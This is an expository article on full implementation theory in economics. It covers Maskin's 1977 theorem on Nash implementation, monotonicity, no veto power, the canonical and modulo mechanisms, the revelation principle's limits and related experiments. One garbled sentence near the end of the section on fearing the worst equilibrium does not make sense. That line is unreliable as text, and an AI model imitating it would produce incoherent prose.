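# Full implementation theory: mechanisms whose every equilibrium gives the desired outcome, and the limits set by Nash equilibrium

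## The design problem: why one good equilibrium is not enough

Full implementation theory is the study of when a designer can write rules under which every equilibrium, meaning every stable combination of participants' choices, gives an outcome the designer wants. It is a branch of mechanism design, the part of economics that works back from a desired result to rules that would produce it. The theory deals with group decisions in which the designer does not know which outcome is right, because that depends on facts only the participants know. For example, a government planning public works does not know how much citizens value them, and an auctioneer does not know what each bidder would pay. The rules therefore have to get this information from participants who may gain by misreporting it.

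Most of the classical results assume complete information, meaning that the participants all know the relevant facts, know that the others know them, and so on, while the designer does not know the facts. This assumption can be realistic. *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Serrano 2003) gives the example of a house renovation in which the owner and the contractor both know how many days the plumber failed to appear, but a court cannot verify it. Here the two parties design the mechanism themselves as a contract, which the court only enforces.

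### States, rules and mechanisms

The economist Eric Maskin (2009) illustrates the problem in *Mechanism Design* with an energy authority that must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. There are two possible states, where a state is a full description of everyone's preferences. The consumers care mostly about the present in state 1 and mostly about the future in state 2, so their rankings of the fuels change between states.

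| Rank | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | gas | nuclear | nuclear | oil |
| 2nd | oil | oil | gas | gas |
| 3rd | coal | coal | coal | coal |
| 4th | nuclear | gas | oil | nuclear |

The authority wants a fuel that both consumers rank first or second, which is oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. A social choice rule is a list like this, giving the outcomes the designer finds acceptable in each state.

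Alice and Bob know the state, but the authority does not. Suppose it asks them, choosing oil if both answer "state 1", gas if both answer "state 2", and tossing a coin if they disagree. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always answers "state 2". Bob prefers oil in both, so he always answers "state 1". The authority therefore tosses a coin every time and gets the right fuel half the time.

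A different game does better. Alice chooses Top or Bottom while Bob, at the same moment, chooses Left or Right, and the pair of choices fixes the fuel:

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: Top** | oil | coal |
| **Alice: Bottom** | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob does better choosing Left whatever Alice does, because he prefers oil to coal and nuclear power to gas. Given Left, Alice prefers Top, which yields oil. In state 2, Alice does better choosing Bottom whatever Bob does, and given Bottom, Bob prefers Right, which yields gas. Each state has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither person gains by changing only their own. In both states, that equilibrium produces the fuel the authority wanted, without the authority having to ask anyone what the state is.

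The general model has a set N = {1, …, n} of agents, a set A of outcomes and a set Θ of possible states. The notation is close to that of Maskin and Sjostrom's standard survey, *Implementation Theory* (2002). Agent i's payoff from outcome a in state θ is uᵢ(a, θ). A social choice rule F assigns to every state θ a non-empty set F(θ) of outcomes in A. If F(θ) always has exactly one member, the rule is a social choice function, written f. A mechanism consists of a set Mᵢ of messages for each agent and an outcome function h, which turns each combination of messages m = (m₁, …, mₙ) into an outcome h(m). In the energy game, the messages are Top, Bottom, Left and Right, and h is the table.

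Write m₋ᵢ for the messages of everyone except agent i. Then m is a Nash equilibrium in state θ if, for every agent i and every alternative message m′ᵢ,

uᵢ(h(m), θ) ≥ uᵢ(h(m′ᵢ, m₋ᵢ), θ).

The theory often uses an equivalent definition of equilibrium, based on lower contour sets. Agent i's lower contour set at outcome a in state θ, written Lᵢ(a, θ), contains all the outcomes that agent i likes no better than a in that state. A combination of messages is an equilibrium exactly when, for every agent, all the outcomes the agent could obtain by changing only their own message lie in that agent's lower contour set at the current outcome. In state 1, with Bob playing Left, Alice can obtain oil or nuclear power. Her lower contour set at oil contains oil, coal and nuclear power, so when the outcome is oil, she cannot gain by changing her message.

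Let E(θ) stand for the set of outcomes that the mechanism's equilibria produce in state θ. Theorists distinguish three degrees of success:

- Full implementation: E(θ) = F(θ) in every state. The equilibrium outcomes are exactly the acceptable ones.
- Weak implementation: in every state E(θ) is non-empty and contains only members of F(θ). No equilibrium is bad, but some acceptable outcomes may never occur.
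- Partial implementation: in every state E(θ) contains at least one member of F(θ). It may contain unacceptable outcomes too.

Suppose that in some state the authority would accept either oil or gas. If a mechanism's equilibria in that state yield both oil and gas and nothing else, it meets the standard of full implementation there. If they yield only oil, it meets only the weak standard, and if they yield oil and coal, only the partial one. For a social choice function, the full and weak standards coincide because each state has only one acceptable outcome. They differ little even for rules with several acceptable outcomes because, as Maskin and Sjostrom note, weakly implementing a rule amounts to fully implementing a narrower rule that picks some of its acceptable outcomes. Partial implementation differs much more from both.

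### The unanimous lie

With a third consumer, Carol, who also knows the state, the authority can ask all three to report it. It then chooses oil if at least two say "state 1" and gas if at least two say "state 2".

If the state is 1 and all three report it, the outcome is oil. Alice would rather have gas, but changing her report wouldn't change the outcome, because two reports of "state 1" would remain. Neither Bob nor Carol can change the outcome alone either, so truth-telling is a Nash equilibrium.

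If all three consumers report "state 2" when the true state is 1, the authority picks gas, which Bob ranks last. If Bob switches to the truth, two reports of "state 2" remain and the authority still picks gas. The unanimous lie is therefore an equilibrium for the same reason that unanimous truth-telling is, because no single consumer can change the outcome. This holds whatever their preferences. Even if all three ranked oil first and gas last, the lie would still be an equilibrium, since two of them would have to change their reports to change the outcome.

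Divided reports are less stable than unanimous ones. With two reports of "state 2" and one of "state 1", either member of the majority can reverse the decision alone, so the combination is an equilibrium only if both of them prefer gas. The number of unanimous equilibria grows with the number of possible states, because for each state θ′, everyone reporting θ′ is an equilibrium whatever the true state is. The set E(θ) therefore contains every outcome that f picks in any state.

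With complete information and three or more agents, the majority mechanism partially implements every social choice function, even one that picks an outcome everyone detests, because truth-telling is always one of its equilibria. The designer therefore cannot use partial implementation to tell which rules are workable.

### The revelation principle and its gap

Much of mechanism design nevertheless rests on a result about single equilibria, the revelation principle. Allan Gibbard first stated it in 1973 for dominant strategies, and several economists extended it later in the decade. In a direct mechanism, each agent reports their private information, called their type. According to the principle, for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism in which truth-telling is an equilibrium and gives the same outcome.

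The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), written as background to that year's economics prize, sketches the short proof. Suppose that in some equilibrium of a mechanism, an agent of type t sends the message m(t). We can build a direct mechanism in which agents report their types, and reporting t′ has the same effect as sending m(t′) in the original. In the original equilibrium, an agent of type t liked sending m(t) at least as well as m(t′), so in the new mechanism that agent likes reporting t at least as well as t′. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, and it gives the same outcome as before.

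The revelation principle greatly simplifies the search for the best result any mechanism could achieve in some equilibrium, since only direct mechanisms need checking. But every inequality in its proof compares an agent's options assuming that the others report truthfully, so the proof doesn't establish what an agent would do if the others lied. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium of the majority mechanism, but the mechanism also has an equilibrium for every possible lie.

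A second difficulty is that moving to a direct mechanism discards every message that nobody sends in the chosen equilibrium, and those unused messages may have been what ruled out the bad equilibria. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, gives an example. Two agents each have a private type, 0 or 1, and each reports a type. Each gets 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. Both telling the truth and both lying are then equilibria, but the designer prefers the truth. Whitmeyer adds a third message, C, with payoffs such that sending C always beats lying and, once neither agent lies, telling the truth always beats C. The only equilibrium left is the truthful one. Nobody sends C in it, but removing C brings back the lying equilibrium. No direct mechanism can make the designer's preferred outcome the only equilibrium, because it has just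 two reports, and giving the designer the top payoff requires using both, one for each type, which leaves none to serve as C.

Whitmeyer proves a converse to the revelation principle. If a designer can restrict attention to truthful direct mechanisms in every environment without loss, the designer must be valuing each mechanism by its best equilibrium. Whitmeyer calls this "a principle of optimism". Payments can weaken the conclusion. With private values, independent types and unrestricted payments, a direct mechanism with a unique, truthful equilibrium can come as close as the designer likes to the payoff of any other mechanism.

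### From Hurwicz to Nash equilibrium

The formal question grew out of a political debate about central planning. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planned economy could match or improve on the market, and Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises denied it. According to Maskin, Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who followed the debate, was frustrated that terms such as "decentralization" were undefined and that neither side had the mathematics to settle anything. In 1960 Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. This definition covered markets, central plans and a great many other arrangements. As Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018) put it in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, this allowed economists to reverse the usual search by starting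 with the properties they wanted and asking whether any mechanism had them.

The early work dealt mainly with how much communication and computation mechanisms require. In 1972 Hurwicz added incentives. In the original sense, a mechanism is incentive-compatible if reporting one's own characteristics truthfully is a dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever the others do. Hurwicz required only that truth-telling be a best reply when the others tell the truth. But this must hold for every set of preferences the others might have, and any report they make would be true for some such set, so the two requirements are equivalent. The first result was that, in a standard economy where people exchange goods, no incentive-compatible mechanism can both leave everyone at least as well off as if they had stayed out and always reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, one where nobody can be made better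 off without making someone else worse off.

The results for voting were worse. A rule is strategy-proof if reporting one's true preferences is a best reply whatever the others report. The Borda count, which gives a candidate more points the higher a voter ranks them, is not strategy-proof. In an example with three voters and four candidates, two voters prefer a, b, c, d in that order and the third prefers b, a, c, d. With four points for first place down to one for last, a gets eleven points and b gets ten when everyone reports truthfully. If the third voter instead reports b, c, d, a, then a falls to nine and b wins. Borda knew of this weakness and, according to Maskin and Sjostrom, intended the scheme only for "honest men".

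The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Gibbard proved in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, shows that a cleverer rule would not avoid this problem. *Nash and dominant strategy implementation* (Laffont and Maskin 1982) states the theorem for single-valued rules on an unrestricted domain, where voters may rank the outcomes in any order. If at least three outcomes can win, such a rule is implementable in dominant strategies if and only if it is dictatorial, meaning that it always picks a top outcome of one fixed agent. The theorem holds as long as every ranking without ties is possible. Indirect mechanisms do not avoid the problem either. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard 1973) derives the theorem from a more general result, that only a trivial game can guarantee every player a dominant strategy whatever the players want.

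One response was to assume more about preferences. For example, if everyone values money in the same additive way, the mechanisms of William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves make truth-telling a dominant strategy, though the payments they require generally don't balance. The other response was to use a weaker condition on behaviour, Nash equilibrium, which requires each agent's strategy to be best only against what the others actually do, not against everything they might do. Postlewaite and Schmeidler acknowledge that theorists adopted it as the "least flawed" concept that gave interesting insights, not because it was especially compelling.

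The change to Nash equilibrium made the multiplicity problem hard to ignore. Economists had mostly ignored it when working with dominant strategies, because they thought an agent would seldom have several that mattered. Groves and John Ledyard in 1977, and Hurwicz and David Schmeidler in 1978, found mechanisms whose Nash equilibria are all Pareto-optimal in particular settings. Maskin's theorem of 1977 gave a general account, complete up to a small gap, of which rules can be implemented in Nash equilibrium.

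### Does the designer have to fear the worst equilibrium?

Full implementation assumes that the designer sets the rules but cannot choose which equilibrium the agents play. If one of the equilibria is bad, nothing in the rules prevents the agents from playing it.

Bad equilibria of this kind are also a practical concern. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites uniform-price auctions, in which every winner pays the same price per unit. Robert Wilson showed in 1979 that bidders in these auctions can divide the goods at a very low price without communicating. Each bids aggressively for any amount smaller than the share they expect, which makes it unprofitable for a rival to take more. Paul Klemperer has reported this sort of tacit collusion in the British electricity market. In a double auction, a buyer and a seller each name a price, and they trade at a price in between if the bid exceeds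 the ask. One equilibrium is as efficient as private information permits, but there are uncountably many others, and in the worst of them the gains from trade are zero. In elections, a shared belief that a candidate cannot win is enough to make voters desert that candidate, which confirms the belief.

Agents also cannot always reach the good equilibrium by talking beforehand. Maskin (2011), in *Nash equilibrium and mechanism design*, borrows a game from Robert Aumann in which two players each choose a cooperative or a cautious action. Both get 9 if both cooperate and 7 if both are cautious. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the cautious player gets 8. Mutual cooperation and mutual caution are both equilibria. Each player gains if the other cooperates, whatever they plan to do themselves, so each has reason to promise cooperation even when planning to be cautious. The promises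 therefore carry no information, and a nervous player chooses the cautious action because it guarantees at least 7.

One objection to this argument is that people may just tell the truth. Thomas Schelling called an equilibrium focal if it stands out so clearly that players expect each other to choose it, and honest reporting is an obvious candidate. Serrano sees this as an attraction of the mechanisms in implementation theory, because their equilibria typically involve telling the truth and may therefore be easy to learn. If truth is focal, three consumers who cannot confer would be unlikely to settle on the same false report, especially one that hurts them all. Insisting on ruling out that equilibrium also limits the designer, because full implementation excludes many rules that partial implementation allows.

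Maskin answers that a designer, unlike an analyst studying an existing game, chooses the game. If some version of the game has only one equilibrium, the designer need not guess which of several equilibria the players will find natural. In some later work, the designer is more cautious and maximises the payoff from the worst equilibrium.

I would not be much of a bet, at any rate, where the participants themselves prefer the lie.

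 Honesty has the weakest pull exactly there.

### A false equilibrium that the workers prefer

Brown, Park and Velez (2026), in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, study such a case, using payoffs that Rafael Repullo devised in 1985. A firm has two workers, each either a beginner or an expert, and only the worker knows which. It wants to pay experts a high salary and beginners a low one. It also wants to give a delicate task to the expert if there is just one, and to split the delicate and the routine work evenly if the two are equally skilled. It asks each worker to report their level and assigns pay and tasks as if the reports were true. A worker's payoff then depends on the two reports as follows:

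| Own report | Beginner, if the other reports beginner / expert | Expert, if the other reports beginner / expert |
|---|---|---|
| "Beginner" | 2 / 4 | 1 / 0 |
| "Expert" | 2 / 4 | 2 / 4 |

The rule is strategy-proof, because experts always do better by telling the truth and beginners do equally well whether or not they lie. But this means that claiming to be an expert is also a dominant strategy for beginners. If both workers always say "expert", two beginners get 4 each instead of 2. An expert paired with a beginner gets 4 instead of 2, and the beginner still gets 4. The false equilibrium therefore hurts the firm but no worker, and at least one worker gains whenever the pair includes a beginner.

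Redesigning the game does not help if the firm wants rules that work whatever the workers believe about each other. Suppose another mechanism has an equilibrium that gives the firm the outcome it wants, and in which each worker's message depends only on their own level and is a best reply whatever the other's level. Now suppose beginners send the message an expert would send. A beginner who does this gets what a beginner gets by claiming expertise in the original game, which is as much as they would get by being honest. Since the honest message was already a best reply, the expert's message is one too. The false equilibrium therefore survives in every such mechanism.

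Brown and colleagues then tested the game on 159 subjects at Texas A&M University, adding a third player whose earnings fell when workers misreported. When the messages had neutral labels, "Option A" and "Option B", both workers chose the "expert" message in 60.8% of cases. Beginners chose the truthful message only about 20% of the time. In another version, subjects had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert", with the payoffs unchanged. Beginners told the truth about 65% of the time in this version, and the false equilibrium became 39 percentage points less frequent. A third version kept the neutral labels but added an option to leave the question unanswered, so that lying was no longer a dominant strategy for beginners. The false equilibrium's frequency fell by only 11 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Few subjects used the extra option, so lying still cost beginners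 almost nothing.

The results partly support both sides. People do favor the truth for its own sake, but most of this effect came from the wording, which the standard theory ignores, and about a third of beginners' reports were false even when the lie was explicit. Beginners in the two-message game also lost no money by lying, whatever the other worker did, so the experiment measures the preference for honesty when people have no financial reason to be honest.

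## Maskin's theorem of 1977: which rules Nash equilibrium can implement

Maskin's theorem concerns agents who all know the state, as the three energy consumers did. In the majority mechanism, their unanimous lie was an equilibrium because no consumer could change the outcome by changing only their own report. Punishing disagreement doesn't help. Serrano considers a designer who acts on any unanimous report and imposes a terrible outcome, such as giving nobody any goods, when the reports differ. An agent who deviates from a unanimous report is then worse off, so every unanimous report is an equilibrium, whether true or false.

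To keep a false report from being an equilibrium, the designer must let at least one agent gain by departing from it. But nobody may gain by departing from a true report, and the designer can't tell which reports are true. Maskin found a condition, now called Maskin monotonicity, that almost fully determines when this is possible.

### Maskin monotonicity

Suppose a rule accepts outcome a in state θ. Monotonicity requires it to accept a in another state θ′ as well, unless a has fallen in someone's ranking relative to some other outcome. Lower contour sets make this precise. Outcome a has not fallen for agent i if everything that i liked no better than a in state θ is still no better than a in state θ′. A social choice rule F is therefore monotonic if, for all states θ and θ′ and every outcome a in F(θ),

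if Lᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every agent i, then a ∈ F(θ′).

The condition depends only on which outcomes lie in each agent's lower contour set at a. If agents reorder the outcomes below a, or those above it, the rule must still select a. The same is true if an outcome moves from above a to below it, since this only improves a's position.

An equivalent form of the condition is often easier to use. If a is in F(θ) but not in F(θ′), there must be some agent i and some outcome b with

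uᵢ(a, θ) ≥ uᵢ(b, θ) and uᵢ(b, θ′) > uᵢ(a, θ′).

Agent i has a preference reversal if i likes outcome a at least as well as outcome b in the first state but strictly prefers b in the second. If a is the right outcome in the first state but not in the second, at least one agent must have such a reversal from a to some other outcome.

Monotonicity is stricter than ordinality, which Serrano defines as the requirement that the choice change only if some agent's ranking of some pair of outcomes reverses. Under monotonicity, the reversal must involve the outcome originally chosen. Ordinality excludes rules that depend on how strongly people feel, such as choosing the outcome with the greatest total utility.

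In the energy example, the authority wants oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Alice's lower contour set at oil shrinks from oil, coal and nuclear power in state 1 to oil alone in state 2, so the rule can drop oil in state 2 without violating monotonicity. Bob's lower contour set at gas shrinks from gas, coal and nuclear power in state 2 to gas alone in state 1, so the rule can also drop gas in state 1. The rule is therefore monotonic.

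Maskin then alters the example so that the rule fails the test. Bob now ranks the fuels nuclear, oil, coal, gas in both states. Alice ranks them gas, oil, coal, nuclear in state 1 and gas, oil, nuclear, coal in state 2. The authority wants oil in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2. The states differ only in how Alice ranks coal and nuclear power, both of which she likes less than oil in either state. Oil has not fallen relative to any other fuel in either person's ranking, so a monotonic rule would have to choose it in state 2 as well.

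### Why every implementable rule is monotonic

The first half of Maskin's theorem is that any rule that some mechanism fully implements in Nash equilibrium is monotonic. The altered energy example shows why. Suppose some mechanism implemented the authority's rule. It would have a pair of messages, one from Alice and one from Bob, that is an equilibrium in state 1 and yields oil.

Suppose Alice and Bob send the same two messages in state 2. Bob's ranking is unchanged, so he still has nothing to gain from a different message. Alice could gain only by getting gas, the one fuel she prefers to oil. But she also preferred gas to oil in state 1, so if another message could have got her gas, she would have sent it then. The pair of messages is therefore an equilibrium in state 2 as well, and it yields oil although the authority wanted nuclear power.

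The general proof follows the same steps:

1. Suppose a mechanism fully implements F, and take any outcome a in F(θ). Full implementation guarantees that some combination of messages m is an equilibrium in state θ and yields a.
2. For each agent i, collect all the outcomes that i could obtain by changing only their own message, and call this i's attainable set at m. Because m is an equilibrium in state θ, the attainable set lies inside Lᵢ(a, θ).
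3. Suppose that a does not fall for anyone between θ and θ′, so that Lᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every i. Each attainable set then lies inside Lᵢ(a, θ′) too, which means that m is also an equilibrium in state θ′.
4. The outcome a is therefore an equilibrium outcome in state θ′. Under full implementation all equilibrium outcomes are acceptable, so a is in F(θ′).

The argument depends on the attainable sets being the same in every state. They are the same because the designer has to fix the outcome function, which turns messages into outcomes, without knowing the state. The state affects only how the agents rank the outcomes they can attain. If a has not fallen in anyone's ranking, no agent has a new reason to deviate from the old messages.

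The proof holds for any number of agents and any mechanism, however complex, so no mechanism can fully implement a non-monotonic rule in Nash equilibrium. Most familiar voting rules are not monotonic in this sense. The last step of the proof requires full implementation, however. Under partial implementation, the equilibrium that carries over to θ′ could be one with an undesired outcome, which is why the majority mechanism could partially implement every social choice function, monotonic or not.

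### No veto power

The second half of the theorem is the converse, which needs an additional condition called no veto power. A rule satisfies this condition if it accepts every outcome that all agents, except possibly one, rank at the top. Formally, if there is an agent j such that uᵢ(a, θ) ≥ uᵢ(b, θ) for every outcome b and every agent i other than j, then a ∈ F(θ).

Maskin's second result is that, with at least three agents, every rule that satisfies both monotonicity and no veto power is implementable in Nash equilibrium.

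Maskin points out that the second condition holds automatically when three or more agents are dividing goods among themselves. Each wants the largest share, so no two of them have the same favourite outcome, which makes it impossible for all but one to agree on a favourite. Serrano concludes that in such economic settings, a rule is implementable if and only if it is monotonic.

The condition can fail in voting. Maskin and Sjostrom show that the Borda count violates it whenever there are more candidates than voters and the voters may rank the candidates in any order. In the earlier Borda example, b won once the third voter put a last, although the other two voters both ranked a first. If the third voter's ranking is sincere, that voter has in effect vetoed a.

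The no-veto-power condition is not necessary, since some rules that violate it are implementable. But monotonicity alone is not sufficient, because some monotonic rules that violate no veto power are not implementable, although Maskin calls the counterexamples "rather contrived".

### The canonical mechanism

Maskin's proof shows how to build a mechanism that implements any given rule satisfying the two conditions. There are several versions, and the one below is Rafael Repullo's, as Serrano presents it.

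Each agent i sends a message (θᵢ, aᵢ, zᵢ) consisting of a state, an outcome and a whole number that may be zero or larger. The outcome then depends on how far the messages agree:

- **Agreement.** If all agents send the same message (θ, a, 0), and a is acceptable in state θ, the outcome is a.
- **Single dissent.** If all agents except one, agent j, send the same message (θ, a, 0), with a acceptable in state θ, then j's proposal aⱼ becomes the outcome if it lies in Lⱼ(a, θ). If it doesn't, the outcome is a.
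- **Integer game.** In all other cases, the agent who names the highest number gets the outcome they proposed. If several agents tie for the highest number, the one who comes first in the numbering of the agents wins.

The agreement clause produces the outcome the designer wants when everyone tells the truth. The single-dissent clause lets one agent expose a lie by replacing a, but only with an outcome that this agent would like no better than a if the others' report were true. The designer can check this without knowing the true state, because Lⱼ(a, θ) depends only on the state that the others announced.

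If the others have told the truth, the dissenter can't obtain any outcome they prefer to a, so the dissenter gains nothing by dissenting. The clause therefore rewards dissent from some false reports but never from a true one, as the designer needed.

The theorem also uses the assumption of three agents to handle a single dissent. If two agents' reports match and the third's does not, the designer can identify the dissenter. With only two agents, a disagreement doesn't reveal which one dissented, so the designer cannot tell whose ranking to check.

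The integer game applies to the remaining combinations of messages. It is meant to prevent bad equilibria there by giving each agent a way to obtain their favourite outcome.

### Proof that the mechanism works

Let θ* be the true state. The proof has to show that every outcome acceptable in θ* is an equilibrium outcome and that no other outcome is.

For any outcome a in F(θ*), suppose that every agent sends (θ*, a, 0). The agreement clause yields a. An agent j who sends a different message becomes a single dissenter and can obtain only outcomes in Lⱼ(a, θ*). Since θ* is the true state, j prefers none of these to a. The messages therefore form an equilibrium, so every acceptable outcome is the outcome of some equilibrium.

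To rule out bad outcomes, take any equilibrium in state θ*, and suppose first that the integer game applies to it. Any agent could get their favourite outcome by proposing it and naming a number higher than everyone else's. This change cannot trigger the single-dissent clause, because the other agents' messages would have to match, and then the integer game would not have applied. Nobody can gain by deviating from an equilibrium, so every agent must already be getting a favourite outcome, and the outcome is acceptable by no veto power.

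If the equilibrium involves a single dissenter j, any other agent can also deviate by naming a positive number. At least two messages then differ from the rest, which starts the integer game, and the agent wins it if their number is high enough. Each agent other than j can therefore obtain their favourite outcome, and in equilibrium must already have it. Since all agents but one rank the outcome at the top, the no-veto-power condition again makes it acceptable.

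The remaining case is agreement on some message (θ, a, 0). If a is acceptable in the true state θ*, there is nothing to prove, even if θ is false. If a is not acceptable in θ*, the rule accepts a in θ but not in θ*. Monotonicity then guarantees a preference reversal, meaning that some agent i likes some outcome b no better than a in the announced state θ but prefers b to a in θ*. Agent i can dissent and propose b, which the single-dissent clause permits because b lies in Lᵢ(a, θ). This makes i better off, so the agreement was not an equilibrium, which completes the proof.

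Monotonicity ensures that if the agents agree on a false report that leads to an undesired outcome, at least one of them gains by deviating. No veto power ensures that any equilibrium in which the agents disagree still gives a desired outcome. The proof covers only equilibria in which each agent sends a definite message, so it leaves open what happens when agents choose messages at random.

### An example with three agents

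In a small example of the mechanism, three agents face three outcomes, a, b and c, and there are two possible states, s and t. Each cell lists an agent's ranking from best to worst.

| True state | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | The rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | a, c, b | c, b, a | b, a, c | a |
| t | c, a, b | b, c, a | b, a, c | b |

The rule satisfies both monotonicity and no veto power. When the state changes from s to t, outcome a falls below c in agent 1's ranking, so monotonicity allows the rule to drop a. When the state changes from t to s, outcome b falls below c in agent 2's ranking, so the rule may drop b. The no-veto-power condition applies only in state t, because the three agents have three different favourites in state s. In state t, agents 2 and 3 both rank b first, and the rule picks b.

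Only two agreements are possible under the mechanism, one on state s with outcome a and one on state t with outcome b. Lower contour sets determine what a single dissenter could obtain in each case:

| The others announce | Agent 1 can obtain | Agent 2 can obtain | Agent 3 can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| state s, outcome a | a, b, c | a | a, c |
| state t, outcome b | b | a, b, c | a, b, c |

Suppose the true state is s and all three agents report it, sending (s, a, 0). Agent 1 gets their favourite outcome. Agent 2 likes a least but can't change the outcome alone. Agent 3 could change the outcome to c, but they like c less than a. Truthful agreement is therefore an equilibrium. Agreement on (t, b, 0) is also an equilibrium in state t, because agents 2 and 3 get their favourite outcome and agent 1, who likes b least, can't change it alone.

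Now suppose the true state is t but everyone sends (s, a, 0). Under the majority mechanism this lie would be an equilibrium. Here agent 1, who prefers c to a in state t, can propose c. The designer allows the proposal because agent 1 ranks c below a in state s, and the outcome becomes c. Agent 1 gains, so the lie is not an equilibrium. Neither of the other agents could gain by deviating. Agent 2 ranks a last in state t but can obtain nothing else, and agent 3 could only change the outcome to c, which agent 3 likes less than a.

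A false agreement on t fails in the same way when the true state is s. Everyone sends (t, b, 0), which yields b. Agent 2 prefers c to b in state s but ranks c below b in state t, so the designer allows agent 2 to propose c. Agent 1, who likes b least, can do nothing, and agent 3 is content with b.

In both cases, c replaces the outcome of the lie, although the designer doesn't want c in either state. The theorem still holds because the new combination isn't an equilibrium either. When agent 1 proposes c in state t, for example, agents 2 and 3 would both rather have b, and either can get it by starting the integer game. The theorem establishes which combinations are stable, but not how the agents would get from an unstable one to a stable one.

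The remaining combinations are those without agreement. An equilibrium among them must give at least two agents their favourite outcome, which is impossible in state s because all three favourites differ. For example, if agent 2 is winning the integer game with the number 7 and getting c, agent 1 can name 8 and get a, agent 3 can then name 9 and get b, and so on without end.

In state t, b is the only outcome that two agents rank first, and it is the outcome the designer wants. In some equilibria the agents do not all send the same message. If agents 2 and 3 send (t, b, 0), for example, the outcome is b whatever agent 1 sends. The mechanism therefore has several equilibria in state t, but all of them give b. In state s, the only equilibrium outcome is a.

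### The integer game and the modulo game

The numbers in the integer game must have no upper limit. Suppose the designer capped them at 100, and in state t all three agents name 100 while agent 1 proposes c. Agent 1 wins the tie and gets its favourite outcome, c. Agents 2 and 3 cannot name a higher number, and since nobody has named zero, neither can create an agreement by changing one message. These messages would therefore be an equilibrium with the wrong outcome.

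A different device, called a modulo game, works with finitely many numbers. In the version Maskin and Sjostrom use, each agent names a number from 1 to n, and agreement requires only that the reported states and outcomes match. When neither agreement nor single dissent applies, the designer adds up the numbers and divides the total by n. The remainder identifies the winner, with zero standing for agent n.

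Suppose there are three agents, and agent 2 names 1 while agent 3 names 3. If agent 1 names 3, the total is 7, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so agent 1 wins. If agent 2 then switches from 1 to 2, the total becomes 8, the remainder is 2, and agent 2 wins. Whatever the others name, each agent can win by choosing the right number, so when agents have different favourites, at least one of them always wants to change their number.

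Critics object that no real institution would contain such a contest. Serrano treats integer games as a method of proof for finding out which rules are implementable, and expects simpler mechanisms for particular applications. Sönmez (2023), in *Minimalist Market Design*, likewise says Maskin's mechanism is plainly not intended for practical use, and classes the theorem as pure basic research.

### From the 1977 working paper to print

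In *Eric S. Maskin*, an autobiographical sketch for the Nobel Foundation, Maskin recalls working on the problem during a postdoctoral year at Cambridge. Kenneth Arrow, Maskin's doctoral supervisor, had introduced Maskin to Hurwicz, whose work suggested the question. Maskin took most of the year to see that monotonicity was the key. The first mechanism was "fairly cumbersome", and the economist Karl Vind, who discussed the paper at a conference in Paris that summer, suggested a simplification. Maskin wrote up the results in the autumn of 1977, during a first term as an assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

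The working paper circulated widely, but its proof of the second half of the theorem was incomplete, as Maskin and Sjostrom acknowledge. Others filled the gap in the following decade. Steven Williams published a proof in 1986 that needed extra assumptions. According to Saijo (1988), in *Strategy Space Reduction in Maskin's Theorem*, the results of Maskin and Williams held when there were finitely many outcomes and the rule satisfied citizen sovereignty, which requires every outcome to be chosen in some state. For infinite sets of outcomes, Williams needed a further restriction.

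Repullo and Tatsuyoshi Saijo removed these assumptions, and the theorem itself needed no correction. Repullo's *A simple proof of Maskin's theorem on Nash implementation* (1987) gave an argument that Maskin later called "especially elegant". Saijo's proof appeared in print a year later but had circulated earlier in *Strategy Space Reduction in the Maskin – Williams Theorem* (1985), which gave a complete proof of the original theorem with no restriction on the number of outcomes or states.

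*Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (Maskin 1999) appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* twelve years after Repullo cited it as "to appear". Serrano puts the full delay in publishing the results at 22 years. Maskin says there seemed little point in publishing a paper that everyone already knew.

The paper had become a standard reference long before then. In 2007 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the economics prize to Maskin, Hurwicz and Roger Myerson for "having laid the foundations of mechanism design theory" (*Press release*, 2007). The Academy singled out Maskin's 1977 paper, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Eric S. Maskin Awarded Nobel Prize in Economics*.

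### How much the agents have to report

The canonical mechanism is demanding because every agent has to describe the preferences of all the others. An implementable rule depends only on how agents rank the outcomes, so they can report everyone's rankings and leave out any other details of the state. But with n agents, each still has to report n rankings, for a total of n².

Saijo cut the requirement to two rankings per agent. The agents are arranged in a circle, and each reports their own ranking, the next agent's ranking, an outcome, and a number no larger than n. Two agents therefore report each ranking, the one who holds it and the one before them in the circle. The mechanisms of Maskin and Williams required the reported outcome to be one that the rule would accept, but Saijo's does not. The theorem still holds with these shorter messages, given monotonicity, no veto power and at least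 three agents.

The reduction grows quickly with the number of agents. With 100 agents, the designer receives 200 rankings instead of 10,000. With ten voters and three candidates, each voter has six possible rankings if ties are not allowed, so a full report of everyone's preferences can take more than 60 million forms (6¹⁰), while a report of two rankings can take only 36.

In 1989 Richard McKelvey showed that agents could announce lower contour sets instead of complete rankings, as Maskin and Sjostrom note. The single-dissent clause uses only this information. Maskin and Sjostrom add that much shorter messages suffice for some rules, including the one that selects the outcomes of a competitive market.

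## What monotonicity rules out and what it allows: voting, single-valued rules and markets

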